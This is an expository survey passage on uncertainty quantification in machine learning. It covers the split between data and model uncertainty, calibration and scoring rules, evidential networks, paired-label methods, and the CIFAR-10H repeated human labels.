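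| Evidence | One network that outputs Dirichlet parameters | How much evidence does the network assign to this input? |
| Sets | A set of plausible label distributions | How different are the distributions that remain plausible? |
| Distance | Hidden representations of the input and the training data | How unlike the training data is this input? |

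## Whether model uncertainty is the part that more data removes

Whichever measure a developer uses, the usual advice for high model uncertainty is to collect more data. That advice rests on three premises:

1. Data uncertainty is irreducible, so further data will not lower it.
2. Model uncertainty is reducible. In Kendall and Gal's words, it can be "explained away given enough data".
3. Mutual information measures the reducible part.

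The coin example satisfies all three premises. Between three throws and 300, the mutual information fell from 0.13 to 0.002 bits, and most of the remaining uncertainty was real randomness. But every throw came from the coin that the forecaster had to predict. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the second and third premises can contradict each other when the training data come from a source other than the one being predicted.

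### A bit that the training data never reveal

Young's problem has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training inputs are 0, and their labels are fair coin flips whatever the value of J. The task is to predict the label at input 1, which always equals J.

A forecaster who doesn't know J must give each label probability one half, so the total uncertainty is log 2, or 1 bit. Anyone who knew J would predict the label with certainty, so the data uncertainty is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. The training labels carry no information about J, so the mutual information is still 1 bit after a million of them, but it would fall to zero after a single label from input 1, which reveals J.

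The tapir is a milder case of the same thing, since more photographs of cats and dogs would teach the network little about it.

Under the inconsistency theorem, no division of uncertainty into two kinds can make model uncertainty both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data. If model uncertainty is the mutual information, then all the uncertainty at input 1 is model uncertainty, and the data uncertainty there is zero. But the uncertainty at input 1 never vanishes with more training data, so by the second definition it must be data uncertainty. The same contradiction arises with variance, because the variance split also assigns all the uncertainty at input 1 to the model term.

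### More data or different data

Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data are on offer. Write I(n) for the expected mutual information after n training examples. Let I_same be the lowest level that unlimited further examples from the same source could reach, and I_new the lowest level if other sources are allowed too. Total uncertainty then has three parts:

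- *Data uncertainty* remains even for someone who knows J.
- *Sample-reducible* model uncertainty is I(n) − I_same, which more of the same data would remove.
- *Mechanism-reducible* model uncertainty is I_same − I_new, which only a different way of collecting data would remove.

For the coin after three throws, the parts are 0.84, 0.13 and 0 bits. For the query at input 1, they are 0, 0 and 1 bit. (If even the new sources leave some doubt about J, I_new is above zero and the three parts don't add up to the total.)

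In a noisy version of the problem, the label at input 1 matches J 90% of the time. The data uncertainty is then 0.47 bits and the mutual information 0.53 bits. Labels from input 0 still have no effect on the mutual information, while ten labels from input 1 reduce it to at most 0.009 bits.

The contradiction is exact only if no training input is ever 1. If even a tiny share of them are, the mutual information eventually falls to zero and the textbook definition holds, but this may take so much data that the problem remains in practice. If one training input in a million is 1, a set of 500,000 examples has a 61% chance of containing none, so on average at least 61% of the model uncertainty remains.

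More data can even raise model uncertainty. If Z is a new observation and Y is the label to be predicted, the expected reduction in model uncertainty is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

where both terms also take the existing data as given. Suppose that J and Y are independent coin flips and that a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the reading, J is no help in predicting Y, so the whole bit of uncertainty is data uncertainty. After it, anyone who learned J could work out Y, so the whole bit is model uncertainty. The first term is 0 and the second is 1, which makes the reduction −1 bit. This reading also breaks the first premise, since it removes the data uncertainty. It can do so because it acts as an extra recorded input, and data uncertainty depends on what is recorded.

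Young found a much smaller effect with ordinary training points. Two hypotheses described a curve the same way between −3 and 3 but differed in how strongly it varied outside that range. All the training points lay inside the range, and the query was at 4. As the number of points rose from 2 to 32, the model uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The points gave no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, but they made each hypothesis's prediction more precise, so the two predictions overlapped less.

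Data that carry no information about J can't lower the mutual information, so a clear fall would show that the source does carry some. Young built a statistical test on this. It detected the fall in all ten runs on a problem with informative training data, and gave no false alarms in ten runs on a problem with uninformative data. The test only works on problems whose possible explanations are known in advance, and a flat curve doesn't show that the source is uninformative, since the decline may just be slow.

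### "Reducible by some data"

One could reply that "reducible" is only meant as reducible in principle by some data, such as one label from input 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define model uncertainty in roughly this way, as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce, and accept that the boundary between model and data uncertainty then depends on which experiments are available.

Young answers that this reply abandons the definition as stated. If any data are allowed, "reducible" adds nothing to "measured by mutual information", and if only some are allowed, the definition has to specify which. Young also argues that researchers still rely on the literal version in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some systems sample more from the same source when model uncertainty is high. Researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows, as Kendall and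 Gal did with their depth networks. At least one estimator, deep evidential regression, has this decline built into its formula.

This answer is convincing for validation, because at input 1 such a check would fail an estimate that correctly stayed at 1 bit and pass one that wrongly fell to zero. It is less convincing for active learning, where the algorithm usually chooses which inputs people should label. Mutual information is 1 bit at input 1 and zero at input 0, so an algorithm using it would request the label for input 1, which settles the question. The counterexample is therefore a stronger objection to the definition than to the measure, provided that somebody can obtain labels from input 1.

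### Ensembles at input 1

The figure of 1 bit depends on a correct posterior over J. In practice, developers would probably use an ensemble, and Young shows two ways in which the disagreement among its members can differ from the true value.

One experiment used the noisy version, where the true mutual information is 0.3681 nats (0.53 bits). Young trained each network on a stream of new problems, each with its own J, to predict the label at input 1 from twelve labels at input 0. After ten training steps, the disagreement among eight such networks was 0.231 nats. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, although the true mutual information had not changed.

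The networks stopped disagreeing because they had learned the task. When a network has no information about J, predicting one half gives the lowest expected loss, and training moved every network towards that prediction. In an ensemble that represented the posterior over J, half the members would predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Each of these networks instead averaged over J internally, much as Kirsch suspects wide networks average over their own parts.

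That result applies to networks trained across many related problems. An ordinary ensemble, trained on a single dataset, can have the opposite trouble, because nothing in the loss constrains its predictions far from the data. Young analyses this for linear models with more weights than training examples. In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, all the training examples have x₂ = 0, so training fits w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble's variance at x₂ = 3 is 9α². If the plausible true values of w₂ have a standard deviation of τ, the correct variance is 9τ². With τ = 1, the correct variance is 9, but the ensemble's variance is 0.09 if α = 0.1 and 900 if α = 10.

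Young confirmed the formula on models with 60 weights trained on 20 examples, using starting scales from about 0.03 to 10, with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble's variance was correct only where α equaled τ.

Young concludes that disagreement within an ensemble reflects the training procedure rather than model uncertainty. This is a little too strong for the linear models, because the error factor, (α/τ)², is the same for every input. The ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by model uncertainty, and only the size of its estimates is arbitrary. Drawing the starting weights from the prior would also correct the size, which is the idea behind anchored ensembling. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two regimes, but the experiments covered only small networks and linear models.

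### Three definitions of model uncertainty

Researchers disagree about what model uncertainty is, even when they leave the word "reducible" out of the definition. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) ask how much model uncertainty a learner has after concluding that the probability of a label is either 0 or 1, without knowing which. Ensemble B is in this position, as is anyone facing Young's query.

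When only two plausible models remain and they contradict each other completely, the amount of model uncertainty depends on how it is defined. It is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, and close to zero if it means the number of plausible models. If it means a lack of support from training data, it depends on how many training examples lie near the input and how quickly one assumes their influence fades with distance.

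| Definition | Young's query at input 1 | A new coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 1 bit, the highest possible | 0.28 bits |
| Number of plausible models | Low, because only two remain | Highest, because every bias remains |
| Support from training data | High, because no example comes from input 1 | High, because nobody has thrown the coin |

Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the second definition to Wimmer and colleagues, whose list of properties, they say, requires the answer to be near zero. The properties don't require this, because A2 and the strict form of A3 conflict in this case. Counting models and measuring their disagreement still give conflicting answers, and no experiment could settle the conflict, because the two definitions describe different quantities.

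Other papers define model uncertainty as total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. Under this definition, any dispute about what counts as data uncertainty is also a dispute about model uncertainty. One such dispute is whether data uncertainty includes the error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which argues that researchers need more concepts than two words can express. "Aleatoric uncertainty", for example, has meant the entropy of the prediction after unlimited training data, the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the average entropy of an ensemble's members. These quantities can be equal, but in Young's problem they aren't. After unlimited training data, the prediction at input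 1 still has an entropy of 1 bit, while its average entropy given J is zero.

Their alternative starts from a decision. Let a be an action, z the unknown outcome and ℓ(a, z) the resulting loss. If pₙ is the model's prediction after n training examples, its uncertainty is the lowest loss it can expect by its own lights:

h(pₙ) = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

where the average takes z from pₙ. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy and squared error gives the variance, as in the loss-based family. Other decisions give other measures. Suppose that missing a tumour costs 10 and an unnecessary operation costs 1. If the probability of a tumour is 0.5, the best action is to operate, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.05, the best action is to wait, and the expected loss is again 0.5. The surgeon's uncertainty is the same in both cases, although the entropies are 1 and 0.29 bits.

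The reducible part is the amount by which this uncertainty would fall on average after m new examples:

R(π, m) = h(pₙ) − E[h(pₙ₊ₘ)]

Here π is the policy for collecting data, and the average covers the data that the policy would actually produce. With unlimited m, R is the reducible uncertainty and the rest is irreducible. The loss, the learning method and the policy therefore determine the split. Under logarithmic loss and exact Bayesian learning, Young's bit is irreducible if the policy only samples input 0, and entirely reducible if it samples input 1.

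R can be negative, as Alamri and colleagues show on their two-class problem with known probabilities. A network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it less certain while bringing it closer to the true probabilities. A model restricted to a straight boundary stayed too uncertain however much data it received, and only a more flexible model corrected that. They therefore ask whether data, computing time or a larger model would reduce an uncertainty, instead of asking only which data would.

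Nobody can observe the effect of unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise giving less weight to the full split and estimating R for a modest m. That estimate still usually requires the model to simulate its own future data, and the simulation gets less reliable as m grows.

They regard mutual information as an estimate of this kind. Under suitable assumptions, it is the reduction in entropy that a Bayesian learner expects from unlimited data. After two heads in three throws, it is 0.13 bits. If the coin is in fact fair, the entropy will eventually rise by 0.03 bits, from 0.97 to 1. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, the entropy will fall by 0.68 bits, to 0.29. The estimate of 0.13 is right on average over the coins the learner considers plausible, but it can be far off for the actual coin.

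Mutual information still works well in active learning. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, the entropy of the prediction was a better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, yet choosing examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. They argue that this is because active learning depends on what the model will learn from the next label. In simple models where they could compute everything exactly, mutual information tracked that short-run gain more closely than entropy did, though they don't claim that this holds in general.

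The decision-theoretic account makes "reducible" precise, but h(pₙ) is still calculated from the model's own prediction. A model that assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer has an h of zero under logarithmic loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking predictions against something outside the model.

### Keeping two names

Few of these critics want to abolish the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues count roughly one new preprint a day in 2024 with one of them in its title or abstract. They agree that the terms quickly convey a method's rough purpose and remain useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. In their article for ICLR Blogposts, they ask only that writers also say exactly what they mean, and suggest the plural "uncertainties" as a reminder that each term covers several things.

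According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that the distinction between data and model uncertainty is sound once the modelling setup is stated, and that its supposed failures are those of particular mathematical frameworks. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) keeps both kinds of uncertainty and adds a third for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate at all. The cat-and-dog network's lack of a class for tapirs would fall under this third kind.

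Much of the difficulty disappears if model uncertainty is defined by what it is about, and whether more data would remove it is treated as a separate question. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, gives a simple test: someone who knew the label probabilities for an input exactly would have no epistemic (model) uncertainty about it. At Young's input 1, the true probability is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which, so the full one bit of uncertainty is model uncertainty, which agrees with the mutual information.

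Physicists already separate these two questions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) keeps the aleatoric–epistemic distinction but combines it with an older one between statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, and systematic uncertainty. Data uncertainty can't be statistical in this sense, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it, but model uncertainty can be either. This division of model uncertainty is close to Young's, since a larger sample reduces the statistical kind, while reducing the systematic kind may require a different instrument or a better theory.

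## What ordinary test labels can check and what they cannot

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the probabilities of an input's possible labels, but a test set records only one label per input. A photograph labeled "cat" has the same label whether the probability of "cat" was 0.6 or 0.99.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, sort the quantities into three levels. The lowest is the outcome, which the test set records. The next is the true label distribution, which exists but is never observed. The highest is the second-order distribution, which describes a learner's belief about the true label distribution. They argue that this highest level has no ground truth, because the right amount of uncertainty depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge as well as on the data. For example, two people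 who see the same three coin tosses may reasonably differ in how uncertain they are about the coin's bias if one of them has already tested other coins from the same mint.

Gawlikowski and colleagues give three reasons why uncertainty estimates are hard to evaluate. First, the quality of an estimate depends on the method used to produce it, so two approximations to the same posterior can differ in quality. Second, there is no ground truth, and it is hard to define one. If researchers defined it as the disagreement among people, they would have to decide how many people to ask and how to choose them. Third, there is no common metric, because researchers express uncertainty as an interval in regression but as an entropy in classification. The missing ground truth is the most serious problem, since researchers could probably agree on a metric if they had correct values to compare with.

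Researchers usually check whether uncertain answers are wrong more often than confident ones. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a proxy that researchers use because nobody can observe a model's true uncertainty. Single labels also allow more exact checks, but only of the averaged prediction, not of the separate estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

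### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, 70% of the scans given a tumour probability of 0.7 should show a tumour. One label per input is enough for this check because it pools many inputs.

For a classifier, researchers usually take the probability of the top class, called the *confidence*, and sort the test inputs into bins by it. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the average confidence, and the points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

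ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier's predictions on 1,000 images fall into two bins. In the first bin, which has 600 images, its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 90% right. In the second, which has 400, its average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 68% right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

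This number depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of forecasts of 0.62 and 0.68, and these come true 72% and 58% of the time. Both averages are 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the error, even though every forecast in it is off by 0.10. Narrower bins avoid this cancellation, but they contain fewer cases, and chance variation then looks like miscalibration. Even if a forecast of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency differs from it by about 0.11 on average in a bin of ten cases, compared with about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000.

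Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still have large errors that a calibration check doesn't detect. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a 0.9 chance of recovery and the other half have a 0.5 chance. A forecast of 0.7 for everyone is calibrated, because 70% of the patients recover, but it is off by 0.2 for every patient.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case. A calibrated model can group inputs in any way and output the average true probability in each group, ignoring differences between inputs in the same group. The extra loss from ignoring these differences is called the *grouping loss*. In the clinic example, the entropy of the 0.7 forecast is 0.88 bits and the average entropy of the true chances is 0.73 bits, so the grouping loss is 0.15 bits.

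Johnson and colleagues note that a lower limit on the grouping loss is easier to find than an upper one. If splitting the patients by age gives recovery rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the grouping loss is at least 0.03 bits. But no number of such splits can show that the patients within each group are alike. A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing the process behind the outcomes. Young cites a 1998 result by Foster that this is possible when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

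Calibration also holds only for a particular population. If the clinic's intake changes so that 80% of the patients have a 0.5 chance of recovery and the rest have a 0.9 chance, only 58% will recover. The blanket forecast of 0.7 is then too high, although each type of patient is as likely to recover as before. Separate forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 would stay calibrated. Both forecasters would have been perfectly calibrated on the old test data, so a calibration check would not have shown which one would become miscalibrated. If the chances themselves change, for example because the clinic adopts a new treatment, both forecasters can become miscalibrated.

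### Scores and prediction intervals

A proper scoring rule detects some of what calibration misses. In the clinic, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.88 bits for the blanket forecast and 0.73 bits for the separate forecasts. But a score on its own is only the sum of data uncertainty and regret. The blanket forecast would score 0.88 bits in all three of these clinics:

| True chances of recovery | Data uncertainty | Regret |
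|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1 for 70%, 0 for 30% | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

Comparing two models' scores is safer than interpreting one model's score alone. The data uncertainty is the same for both models on the same inputs, so the difference between their expected scores is the difference in their regret. This shows which model is better, but not how far its expected score is from the best possible score.

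Jiménez and colleagues average the expected score over training sets and training runs, and split it into noise, bias and variance. The variance depends only on how much the predictions scatter, so repeated training on fresh data can reveal it. The bias is the distance between the typical prediction and the true label distribution, and it can't be separated from the noise with only one label per input.

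Johnson and colleagues cite a general result from Barber (2020) that, with only one outcome per input, nobody can tell how close a model is to the true label distribution without making assumptions about that distribution. The usual assumption is that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, which is how the network in the earlier example could learn a probability of 0.7 from 100 similar pictures. But those pictures could also be 70 that certainly show cats and 30 that certainly show dogs, with some small detail distinguishing the two groups.

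The counterpart of calibration for prediction intervals is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. *Conformal prediction* gives any regression model intervals with guaranteed coverage. For 90% coverage, one can calculate the model's absolute error on each of 99 held-out examples and find the 90th smallest. The interval for a new input extends that far on either side of the prediction. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any shape of noise.

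This guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Suppose the predicted means are exact and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. Intervals that extend about 3.8 units to either side cover 90% of outcomes overall, but they cover nearly 100% for the first half and only 80% for the second. If all new inputs came from the noisier half, coverage would fall to 80%. Correct coverage also doesn't show whether intervals are wide because the data are noisy or because the model's predictions are inaccurate, since both lead to wider intervals.

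### Two ensembles that single labels cannot separate

In the earlier example, the two members of ensemble A both predict 0.5, while those of ensemble B predict 0 and 1. By the entropy split, A has only data uncertainty and B has only model uncertainty. Both ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5, so they get the same calibration error and the same score on every test set. A score that looks at the members individually can't separate them either.

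Two hypothetical worlds in which no input occurs twice illustrate why. In the first, which matches ensemble A, label 1 has a true chance of 0.5 for every input. In the second, which matches ensemble B, a separate hidden coin flip for each input has set that chance to either 0 or 1, and nothing in the input reveals which. If each input has only one label, the labels are independent fair coin flips in both worlds.

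Now let L(Q, y) be any loss for reporting the second-order distribution Q when the label turns out to be y. Its expected value in both worlds is

½ L(Q, 0) + ½ L(Q, 1)

The ensemble with the lower value scores better in both worlds, including the one that the other ensemble describes. No choice of L lets each ensemble score better in its own world, and adding a million more inputs with single labels would not change this. The same argument applies to any two second-order distributions with the same average.

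Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) study the question more formally in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a second-order loss proper if a learner who believes Q can't expect a lower loss by reporting something else, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Their theorems rule out proper losses under either of two conditions.

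The first condition requires the loss to vary almost continuously with the report and to be lower exactly when the report gives the recorded class a higher average probability. This part of the classification theorem is too broad as stated, because with two classes, squared error applied to the average prediction meets the condition and is proper. But it gives A and B the same loss, so it isn't strictly proper.

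The second condition covers losses that sometimes favour a report giving the recorded class a lower average probability, as losses that penalise certainty can. With two classes, the condition implies that one report has a lower loss than another whichever label is recorded. A learner who believes the report with the higher loss would therefore never report it.

Training a model to report its model uncertainty accurately requires a strictly proper loss, and the two-worlds argument is enough to rule one out. According to Bengs and colleagues, the difficulty arises because the loss compares a second-order distribution with an outcome and skips the level between them, the label distribution. They conclude that learning about model uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the result.

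### Tests of evidential networks

This affects the Dirichlet networks described earlier, which learn to output a second-order distribution from single labels. Many of them minimise a loss of the form

L(Q, y) = E[ℓ(p, y)] + λ KL(Q ‖ Q₀)

The average is over label distributions p drawn from Q, ℓ is an ordinary loss, and Q₀ is a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues (2022) point out that the first term is smallest when Q puts all its weight on a single p. For a fair coin under squared error, splitting the weight evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.26, while putting all of it on 0.5 gives 0.25. Without the second term, a learner who had seen two heads in three throws would therefore be certain that the chance of heads is 2/3.

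The second term prevents this by penalising certainty, but the developer chooses its strength, λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated throws of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the fitted Q on a grid where the maximum was 9.97 bits. After ten throws, the entropy was 0 bits for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 bits for λ = 0.1 and 9.96 bits for λ = 10. After 100,000 throws, it had fallen to 1.6 bits for λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits for λ = 10.

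The simulation shows clearly that λ sets the scale of the reported doubt. It is weaker evidence that the doubt persists as data is added, because the doubt did fall with more data. The results also seem to depend only on the number of throws divided by λ, as they would if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset. Evidential networks apply the penalty to every training example, so the total penalty grows with the data.

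Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the 2022 proofs, which take the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero instead of minus infinity. Their own analysis covers several popular training objectives and shows that these all fit the network to a fixed target. With a flat Q₀ and logarithmic loss, the target for class k is

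αₖ = 1 + p*(k|x) / λ

The number of training examples doesn't appear in it. For the coin with λ = 0.01, the precision (the sum of the αₖ) is 102 after both three throws and 300, while the exact posterior has a precision of 5 after three throws and 302 after 300. The network would therefore be far too certain after three throws and too uncertain after 300.

Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real data. As the training set grew, the networks became more accurate but their mutual information stayed almost constant. The estimate of data uncertainty changed with λ, although λ is unrelated to the noise in the data. They conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. As a remedy, they trained several networks on random subsets of the data and trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The single network's model uncertainty fell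 as the training set grew.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing evidential networks with a *reference distribution*. This is the spread of predictions an ordinary network would give if it were retrained many times, each time on a new training set of the same size. Drawing new training sets requires a known data source, so they made one with inputs from 0 to 0.5, where the probability of label 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back. They retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets and compared the spread of its predictions with the Beta distributions (Dirichlet distributions for two classes) from evidential networks.

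The evidential networks' estimates didn't match the reference. Without a penalty, networks that averaged the loss over Q estimated almost no model uncertainty. With a penalty, their estimates were higher but still wrong, especially where there were no training data. Other evidential networks apply the loss to the average prediction instead. This leaves the precision arbitrary, as in an ordinary classifier, and repeated runs on the same data gave very different results. Changing λ from 0 to 0.5 didn't bring the networks much closer to the reference.

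Jürgens and colleagues explain the penalty as an "uncertainty budget": the penalty's strength fixes the total doubt across the training examples, regardless of how much the data justify. They don't regard their reference as the true model uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture and the training method. It also leaves out estimation bias, the error that all the retrained networks share. Their result is strong evidence against taking these networks' uncertainty values literally, though the networks may still rank inputs usefully.

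### What a second label adds

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half of them may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the two cases look the same. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

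The same calculation works for intermediate cases. If the chance of label 1 for an input is p, two independent labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p varies over a group of inputs with mean m and variance V, the average probability of agreement is

m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

When the mean is one half, the agreement rate is ½ + 2V. The variance V is 0 in ensemble A's world and ¼ in B's, so the agreement rates are ½ and 1. In the clinic where half of the patients have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.5 chance, V is 0.04. If we could observe two independent outcomes for each patient, they would agree 66% of the time, compared with 58% if every patient's chance were 0.7. About 1,000 pairs would be enough to tell these rates apart reliably.

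For a calibrated model, V is also the regret under squared error, averaged over the inputs that receive the same prediction. One can therefore check model uncertainty by counting outcomes. For example, after a coin lands heads in two of three throws, the posterior for its probability of heads has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, if all probabilities were equally likely beforehand. If many coins with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 are thrown, and those with this result are each thrown twice more, both throws should come up heads in 0.36 + 0.04 = 40% of cases. A forecaster who was certain that each coin's probability of heads was 0.6 would expect 36%.

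Pairs are just as useful in regression. Lahlou and colleagues (2021), cited by Johnson and colleagues, trained a model to predict the squared difference between two outcomes for the same input. On average, half of this squared difference equals the noise variance, and the calculation doesn't use the model's predicted mean. In the earlier example, where the noise variance was 1 and the mean was off by 2, pairs would give the correct value of 1 instead of 5.

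All of this requires the two labels to be independent draws from the true label distribution. If two doctors share a habit of misreading a certain kind of scan, their extra agreement will look like model uncertainty.

### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. The model predicts the first label, then sees it, and then predicts the second. They call the use of the first label "cheating". A model that already knows the label probabilities gains nothing from it, so any change in the second prediction indicates model uncertainty. For a label y, the estimated variance of its true chance is

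V(y) = p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)]

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has seen y as the first label. In ensemble B's world, this probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.25. In A's world it stays at 0.5 and V is zero.

They prove that a model's predictions for pairs are calibrated if and only if the model is *second-order calibrated*, which means that it gives the correct mean and covariance of the true probabilities within each group of inputs that it treats alike. So if such a model predicts 0.5 for some coins with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins are guaranteed to have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For two classes, a held-out set of pairs can give valid intervals of this kind even if the model is badly calibrated, so Barber's impossibility result doesn't apply to paired labels.

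The test of the method used photographs that were each labelled by more than 50 people, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. It compared each method's average predicted variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over classes. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
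|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs with an ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP alone | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

(An *epinet*, introduced by Osband and colleagues in 2021, represents model uncertainty by feeding a random extra input through a fixed network and a trained one.)

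The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its predicted variance stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, so neither figure reflected the decline. The other methods trained on the same two labels per image, but as separate examples, without information about which labels belonged together. This favours the pair method, but the experiment was meant to test the benefit of that information. On this small dataset, some pair-trained models overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a small penalty.

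They also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a given digit is even. For each statement y the model generated, they calculated the ratio p(y) / p(y | y). If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements can't exceed one minus the average ratio. This limit mostly held, but some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, so calibration over pairs of whole sentences is evidently hard to achieve. In rare cases the ratios reached about 10,000, usually when the generated statement was malformed.

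### More than two labels and joint predictions

Two labels per input determine the variance of the true chances in a group of inputs, but not their whole distribution. Suppose that the chance of label 1 is 0.25 for half of the inputs in one group and 0.75 for the other half. In a second group, the chance is 0 for one eighth of the inputs, 0.5 for three quarters and 1 for one eighth. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, so pairs of labels agree equally often. But the average data uncertainty is 0.81 bits in the first group and 0.75 bits in the second.

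Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define *higher-order calibration*, which requires the predicted second-order distribution to match the actual spread of true label distributions among all inputs that receive that prediction. When this holds, the average entropy computed from the prediction equals the true data uncertainty averaged over those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of their true label distributions from the mean. This guarantee holds without assumptions about the data source, and anyone with enough labels per input can test an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network for higher-order calibration.

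With k labels per input, we can check a weaker version that fixes the first k moments of the spread (mean, variance and so on). Two labels are enough for the variance split, but the entropy split needs more, and telling the two groups above apart takes four. The error from using finitely many labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while the number of examples needed for the correction procedure grows like the number of classes to the power k. With ten classes, going from two labels to four multiplies that factor by 100.

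The guarantee also applies only to averages over a group. A model that gives every X-ray the same prediction can satisfy it by reporting the full spread of chances in the population. Its uncertainty estimates would be correct on average but useless for deciding which scans need a second look. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, also happen only once, so no hospital can collect a second independent outcome for the same patient in the same condition.

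Osband and colleagues instead score *joint predictions* for several inputs at once, which can work with one label per input. For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair and another considers every bias equally likely. Both give the next throw a 0.5 chance of heads, but they give two heads in a row probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the joint logarithmic loss is 10 bits for the first forecaster and about 3.5 bits for the second, who expects to learn from each throw.

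This only works when different inputs share something unknown, such as the coin's bias. In the ensemble B example, a separate coin flip had set each input's chance, so one input's label would give no information about another's. The result also depends on the particular coin. If it lands heads five times in ten, the forecaster who was certain the coin was fair has the lower loss, 10 bits against 11.4, even if that certainty was only a lucky guess. Checking whether the other forecaster was uncertain by the right amount would take many coins, each with its own unknown bias.

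## Repeated human labels as a substitute for the true label distribution

Two independent labels per input show how much the true label probabilities vary within a group of inputs. With about fifty labels, one can estimate the probabilities for a single input and use the estimate in place of p*(y|x). People provide these labels, and the *annotator distribution* is the share of them who choose each label.

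### Collecting the votes

The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to classify all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. After a training phase, each worker classified 200 images, 20 from each of the ten classes, by clicking one of the class names displayed around the image. The positions of the names differed between workers. The researchers told workers to answer quickly and accurately but set no time limit.

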